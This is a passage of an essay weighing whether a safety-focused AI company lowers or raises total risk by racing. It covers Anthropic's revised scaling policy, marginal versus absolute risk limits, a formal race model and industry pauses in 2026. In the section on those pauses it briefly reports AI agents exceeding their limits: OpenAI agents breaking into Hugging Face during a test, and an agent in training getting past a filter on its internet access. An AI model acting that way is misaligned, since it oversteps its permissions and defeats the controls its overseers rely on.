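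| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| Competitors are close, and at least one of them has weak protections | Nothing about delay |

The last row follows from the other two, although it isn't written in the policy. It is also the situation in the careful developer's argument.

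A short calculation shows why a lead matters so much. Suppose that launching now carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that another year of safety work would lower this to 3%. A rival's launch would carry a 20% risk, and whoever launches first settles the outcome. If the rival has a probability x of launching during that year, the total risk from waiting is

20% × x + 3% × (1 − x)

This is below 5% as long as x is below about 12%. If the rival's launch would carry a risk of only 10%, the company should wait as long as x is below about 29%. So a company that exaggerates how reckless its rivals are will wait too little.

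Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. The older policy already had an escape clause in a footnote, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could be very expensive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. But they point out that a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway will not have the same effect.

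Commenters on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) were harsher. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. He argued that a commitment the company can change at any time is not a commitment. Another objected that a leading AI company could help build political support for a pause, rather than take the current level as given, by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. A defender of the change replied that political will to slow AI down had turned out far weaker than many people had hoped.

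The commenters seem right about the promise. Anthropic had a reasonable case for changing it, but a company can nearly always find a less careful rival, so an exception for careless rivals will nearly always apply.

### Small shares of a large risk

A company that relies on this argument usually points to its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, instead of the total. Anthropic says that if it justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds when the risk from the whole industry is high, it will compare itself with its competitors, explain the benefits and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the trust that helps choose its directors must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total.

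That promise matters because marginal risks can be tiny even when the total risk is large. Suppose a certain way of training AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, each company that uses it has an independent 60% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Companies using the method | Total risk | Added by the last company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 12.0 points |
| 2 | 16.8% | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 18.7% | 1.9 points |
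| 4 | 19.5% | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 19.8% | 0.3 points |

The fifth company adds only 0.3 percentage points of risk, but because the five companies are identical, each can truthfully say that it adds only 0.3 points to the risk from the other four. These marginal risks add up to 1.5 points, yet the risk would fall by 19.8 points if all five stopped. Karnofsky would presumably answer that nobody can make that decision for all five. That is true of any single company, but a government that regulates them all could do it.

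The result also depends on what the company compares itself with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which risk rises across the industry while each step looks small. For example, if each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, 25 releases can raise the risk from 0.1% to 1.1%. European transport regulators have a rule that looks similar but is safer, because it allows a new system no more risk than the existing state of the art.

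In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) prefer using marginal risk only for dangers that already exist and that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. A takeover by an AI system is a new danger. Without such AI the risk is zero, so the marginal risk is the whole risk. They also note that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

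### Who sets the limit

Koessler and colleagues want companies to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, because it is harder for a company to accept a level of risk it has already called unacceptable. But a company with a limit has a motive to produce an estimate just below it, and nobody can estimate these risks reliably yet. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to decide which AI abilities require which protections, and then basing most decisions on tests of those abilities. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the limits, because most of the people at risk are outside the company.

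The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes some way towards this. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it requires companies to apply criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of a model's abilities, and protections that users get around. They found that companies' own policies often leave the margin out.

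Whether a limit applies to marginal or absolute risk matters more than the exact number. In the five-company example, a limit of one percentage point on marginal risk would let all of the companies go ahead, but a 1% limit on the risk each would carry alone would stop them all, since that risk is 12%.

An absolute limit could still forbid a company from doing something that makes the world safer. Ziosi and colleagues describe a risk management principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if it comes with an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. This is the careful developer's argument in safety engineers' terms. But AI companies mostly judge one risk at a time and rarely explain how they add risks together, so outsiders would find it hard to check whether the reduction was as large as the risk.

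### How joining a race can create the danger

The assessment so far has treated the rivals' behaviour as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which it can change. Each team has a level of skill, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first, so caution slows a team down. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is how much it minds losing.

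If there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's skill, each team chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team's own cut only matters if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. So each extra rival makes cutting corners more attractive.

When μ = 2 and e = 0.5, four teams all choose full safety, and the risk is zero. If a fifth team joins, every team chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk is 20%. The fifth team could cite this risk as its reason for taking part, although its own entry created the risk.

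In the same model, adding a careful company as a fifth team makes the race more dangerous even if it always chooses full safety, whatever the others do. The careful team never causes a disaster itself and wins about 15% of the time, but the other four lower their safety to about 0.88 because they now have one more competitor. The total risk is then about 10%.

In this model, a careful newcomer does harm in a fairly safe race but makes hardly any difference in one that was already dangerous. With e = 1, four teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. A careful fifth team wins only about 4% of the time, the others cut their safety slightly further, and the risk stays at almost exactly 50%.

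The model leaves out most of what Karnofsky hopes to achieve, because no team in it can make it easier for another to be safe. But it does raise a problem for his plan to inform the world about what AI can do. If every team's skill is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, because with more the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake. With four teams, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, making skills public raises the average risk from zero to about 39%. Evidence of exactly how close a rival is could therefore make teams less careful, even though evidence that AI is dangerous may make people more careful.

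Something like the fifth team's reasoning has helped to start real companies. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly coming and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, according to emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They and others founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff with their own safety concerns founded Anthropic. Each new company became a rival that the next one could cite as a reason to enter. If five companies all enter because each considers itself the most careful, at least four are wrong. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, since the founders most confident in their own carefulness are the most likely to go ahead.

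### The pauses of 2026

The summer and autumn of 2026 gave some evidence about whether companies can slow down and whether others follow. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies were therefore able to pause alone, and Anthropic did so six months after dropping its commitment.

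These pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so it evidently hadn't lost its place among the leaders. Nobody can infer from this what a company would lose by pausing for two years.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5.

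On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access. Within days, the company announced that it was pausing more of its work: other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Other companies carried on. Google announced a new leading model on 30 September, though with restricted access at first. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

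This is mixed evidence for Karnofsky's view that rivals simply want to race. Altman's reply suggests that at least one large rival will match some safety measures, and Amodei's call for coordination makes little sense if nobody would ever agree to it. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents rather than a competitor's restraint. By early October 2026, no leading company had clearly slowed down because another had done so first.

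Governments could have enforced a slower pace, but the American government showed little interest in doing so. In late September President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. Karnofsky's claim that one company can't rely on regulation to slow the others down looks stronger than his claim that the others would never agree to slow down.

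### Filling in the numbers

The illustrative figures below show what the defender and the critic of the trade disagree about. They are not estimates by Anthropic or its critics. Both sides start from the same 20% risk if the company stays out. The last column shows how the defender's total changes when one of the critic's figures replaces the defender's own.

| Input | Defender | Critic | Defender's total with the critic's figure |
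|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the rivals' risk from the company's safety work and influence | 3 points | 2 points | 19.6% |
| Share of this fall that safer alternatives would not achieve | Two-thirds | Half | 19.4% |
| Rise in the rivals' risk because the company competes with them | 0.5 points | 3 points | 21.4% |
| Risk that the company causes a catastrophe itself | 0.5% | 1% | 19.3% |
| **Total risk if the company builds AI** | **18.9%** | **22.8%** | |

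On the defender's figures, the company's safety work lowers the rivals' risk by two points and competition raises it by half a point, which gives a survival chance of 81.5%. Multiplying this by the 99.5% chance that the company causes no catastrophe itself gives 81.1%. The total risk is therefore 18.9%, about one point lower than it would be without the company. On the critic's figures, the company raises the total risk by nearly three points.

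The effect on rivals is the only input that reverses the defender's conclusion by itself. This is partly because the two sides were given such different figures for it, but a wide gap seems reasonable, since the effect of a careful newcomer in the race model ranged from almost nothing to ten points. The company should stay out if its competition would raise rivals' risk by more than about 1.6 points with the defender's other figures, or about 0.2 points with the critic's.

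Even if we raised the assumed risk without the company to 50%, which is closer to Karnofsky's own odds, the defender would still favor building and the critic would still favor staying out.

Some of the other inputs have better evidence. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety policies similar to Anthropic's, and say that these policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. This benefit would have been harder to achieve from outside the industry. But they worry that the same companies will now weaken their policies too, so some of the benefit may not last. Karnofsky also believes that outside groups can do as much good as a leading company, which is a reason not to credit the company with all the gain.

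The company's own risk is harder to judge from outside. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The defender's figure of 0.5% would therefore depend mostly on the company's own claims, and it would have to include the chance that the company's safety argument is wrong.

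Someone who finds both sets of figures plausible would need to be at least 72% confident in the defender's for building to lower the expected risk. Judging each option by its worst plausible probabilities would favour staying out, because the risk would be 22.8% with building and 20% without it. The defender's case would also fail a test that required the benefit to be at least three times the harm, since the benefit of two percentage points is about 2.2 times the combined harm from competition and the company's own AI. Even a much better result wouldn't mean that the people exposed to the risk had consented to it.

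A company already in the race faces a different comparison, because leaving may not undo the harm it did by joining. On the critic's figures, the total risk is 22.8% if the company stays. If its rivals would keep racing just as hard without it, the world would lose its safety work and still bear the three points of extra risk, for a total of 23%. Someone could then think that founding the company was a mistake but that it should, by a narrow margin, carry on. If leaving lowered the risk from rivals by even one point, the total would be 22% and the company should leave.

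The company might also do better by staying in the industry but well behind the leaders, where it would put less pressure on them. A commenter on Karnofsky's post thought Anthropic had promised not to advance AI capabilities, though many employees disputed that it had broken such a promise. Karnofsky thinks some of the benefits go only to a competitive company at the frontier. He would have to show that those benefits outweigh the extra pressure a frontier company puts on its rivals. The best evidence would be a record of what the rivals did when the company sped up or slowed down.
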